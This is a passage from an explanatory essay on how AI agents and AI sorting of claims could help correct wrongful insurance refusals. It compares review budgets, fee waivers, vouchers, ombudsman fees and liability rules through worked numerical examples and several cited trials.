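Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay 1,000 policyholders. Fifty have a lawyer or a capable relative who can help, and 40 of them get their money. Nobody else does. If AI agents then make it easy for all 1,000 to appeal and half succeed, 500 people get their money, even if nobody can afford human help anymore. Among the 50 who used to have human help, 25 succeed instead of 40, so 15 lose out, while 475 of the other 950 gain.

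The gains could be largest for people with the least time and money. Horný suspects that low-income patients contest fewer refusals because they can't spend hours on the phone, and an AI agent can. KFF expects that AI tools may help patients appeal and may prevent some of the administrative errors that lead to improper refusals. Administrative problems such as a missing form don't call for much human judgment, and on HealthCare.gov, insurers gave administrative reasons for 25% of in-network refusals and lack of medical necessity for only 5%.

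Some trials also support this view. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among people who used it than among people on a waiting list. That comparison is useful for people who would otherwise wait for a therapist, but it doesn't show whether people who already have one should switch. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when one raised a safety concern, and users of an ordinary chatbot may not get that human attention.

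The same year, the World Bank reported a trial in Nigeria that gave secondary school students six weeks of after-school lessons with an AI tutor and a teacher in the room. These students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test than students without the extra lessons. The teacher and the additional hours may account for part of the gain.

An experiment led by researchers at Oxford had a less encouraging result. They gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical cases and asked what might be wrong. AI models given the full descriptions identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than 35%, no better than a control group that used search engines or other methods of their choice. Users often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask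 better questions. Still, an agent can't use facts the policyholder never mentions, such as that he was away when the pipe burst.

AI help should be compared with the help the same person would have had without it. Most people with a refused claim would have had none, so even a mediocre AI is an improvement. The houseboat owner might have had an adjuster who understood his claim, so his result could get worse even as the average improves.

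People also need someone to act on their appeals. The policyholder's agent can write an excellent letter, but if the insurer's AI rejects it because of the same mistake about stains, he still doesn't get paid. The insurer can't give everyone a human review, so outcomes depend heavily on which refusals its adjusters look at.

### What $20,000 of reviews can correct

Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims a year, 500 of them wrongly, and has $20,000 for reviews, enough for 1,000. A review of a wrong refusal catches the error 80% of the time. The table compares three ways to use the reviews, assuming that 1,000 people appeal, that a fifth of their refusals are wrong, and that an AI sorting system puts 300 of the 500 wrong refusals among the 1,000 it rates most doubtful.

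| Which refusals adjusters review | Wrong refusals among them | Corrected | Left uncorrected | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 460 | $500 |
| The 1,000 that people appeal | 200 | 160 | 340 | $125 |
| The 1,000 that the AI considers most doubtful | 300 | 240 | 260 | $83 |

Sorting refusals before review corrects six times as many mistakes as random review. It also reaches people who would never have appealed, such as a retiree who doesn't know he can appeal. Checking all 10,000 refusals at 20 cents each would cost $2,000. If the insurer paid for this from the same budget, it could afford 900 reviews and would correct about 216 refusals.

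Of the 260 wrong refusals that remain after sorting, adjusters review 60 and miss the mistake. The other 200 never reach an adjuster, and they may not be spread evenly across ordinary and unusual cases. Suppose 400 of the 500 wrong refusals are ordinary and 100 are unusual, like the houseboat. If the AI flags 280 of the ordinary cases and 20 of the unusual ones, adjusters correct 224 and 16. A wrongly refused policyholder then has a 56% chance of getting his money if his case is ordinary, but only 16% if it is unusual.

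Random review would give both of them an 8% chance, so even the houseboat owner is better off with sorting in this example. That changes if the AI flags fewer than 10% of the unusual mistakes, because random review reaches 10% of everything. Suppose it flags five unusual cases and 295 ordinary ones. Adjusters would then correct only four unusual refusals, compared with eight under random review, but an insurer that looked only at total corrections would not notice, because the total would still be 240.

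Appeals can catch mistakes that the AI's sorting misses, because a policyholder may have information about his case that the AI lacks. The insurer could use 800 reviews for flagged refusals and keep 200 for people who appeal refusals the AI didn't flag. If the flagged cases contain mistakes at the same rate as before, and a fifth of the appealed refusals are wrong, adjusters correct 192 flagged refusals and 32 appealed ones. The total falls from 240 to 224, but the houseboat owner can reach a person. The insurer should tell him in the refusal letter that he can appeal.

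### Who could pay for the reviews

Fee waivers help people who can't afford to appeal. When an American health insurer upholds a refusal of coverage, patients can take some kinds of cases to an independent reviewer, whom the insurer pays. Federal rules let states charge patients up to $25 for this review. Patients pay nothing if the fee would be a hardship, and those who win get their money back, much like the $20 deposit for appeals.

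Yet in 2024, patients took only 4% of upheld refusals to an independent reviewer, among HealthCare.gov insurers with at least ten such cases. Some refusals didn't qualify for review, but a fee of $25 or less can hardly explain the rest. Waiving the fee doesn't help people who have never heard of the review or are too ill to ask for one.

A voucher gives people money to spend on a reviewer they choose. In 2021 the British government began offering separating parents in England and Wales up to £500 toward family mediation. A city with $20,000 could give 1,000 people with low incomes a $20 voucher each for an independent review of a refused claim. Recipients would still have trouble telling a real review from a fake one, and the reviewer could not reverse the refusal. Vouchers for licensed engineers' reports might also push up engineers' rates, because training more engineers takes years.

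Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles consumers' complaints about banks and insurers for free, and it can order firms to pay compensation. In 2025 it charged most firms £650 for each case after the first three in a year, even if the firm had done nothing wrong. A service funded this way can hire more people when complaints increase, whereas an advice office with a fixed grant has to make people wait.

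The fee is more than the $600 claim, so an insurer might pay a weak claim just to avoid it. A company that files complaints in bulk could exploit this. In April 2025 the ombudsman began charging professional representatives £250 a case after their first ten in a year, and it refunds most of it if the customer wins. A policyholder who uses his own AI agent doesn't pay the £250.

A charge for each overturned decision would target mistakes more directly. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly makes a platform pay the outside body's fees if a user wins a dispute, and it protects even people who use the platform for free. Like the penalty for a faked review, the charge has to be larger when fewer cases are detected. Suppose one in ten wrongly refused policyholders appeals, and reviewers catch the mistake in 80% of those appeals. The insurer then has to correct 8% of its wrong refusals and keeps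 $600 on each of the others, for an average gain of $552 per wrong refusal. The charge would have to be $6,900 per overturned decision to cancel that gain.

If an independent reviewer looked at every refusal, the insurer would keep the $600 on only 20% of its wrong refusals, and a charge of $150 would be enough. But reviewing all 10,000 refusals would cost $200,000.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and HealthCare.gov plans have no such rule. According to KFF, the government's health inspector general has suggested that automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look more closely at the first appeal. This may partly explain why 67% of their patients' appeals succeed, compared with 47% and 43% in the other two programs, though the programs also cover different patients.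 Automatic review doesn't help the large majority of patients who never appeal.

Liability lets the insurer decide how to prevent mistakes, and the insurer may choose to buy human reviews. In Washington State, a policyholder whose insurer unreasonably refuses a claim can sue for up to three times his loss, plus his lawyer's fees. For the kitchen floor, three times the loss is $1,800. Suppose one in ten wrongly refused policyholders sues and wins the maximum, plus $5,000 in fees. The insurer then pays an average of $680 per wrong refusal, which is $80 more than the $600 it gains by refusing.

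At that level of liability, a $20 review pays for itself only if more than 31% of the refusals under review are wrong. Only 30% of the refusals that the AI flagged are wrong, so reviewing them costs slightly more than it saves. If one policyholder in nine sued, the threshold would drop to 16%, and the insurer would save money by having adjusters review every flagged refusal.

AI agents could make lawsuits more common by helping people sue without a lawyer, but the insurer would then have no legal fees to reimburse when those people won. At $1,800 a case, wrong refusals would still save the insurer money unless more than a third of wrongly refused policyholders sued and won.
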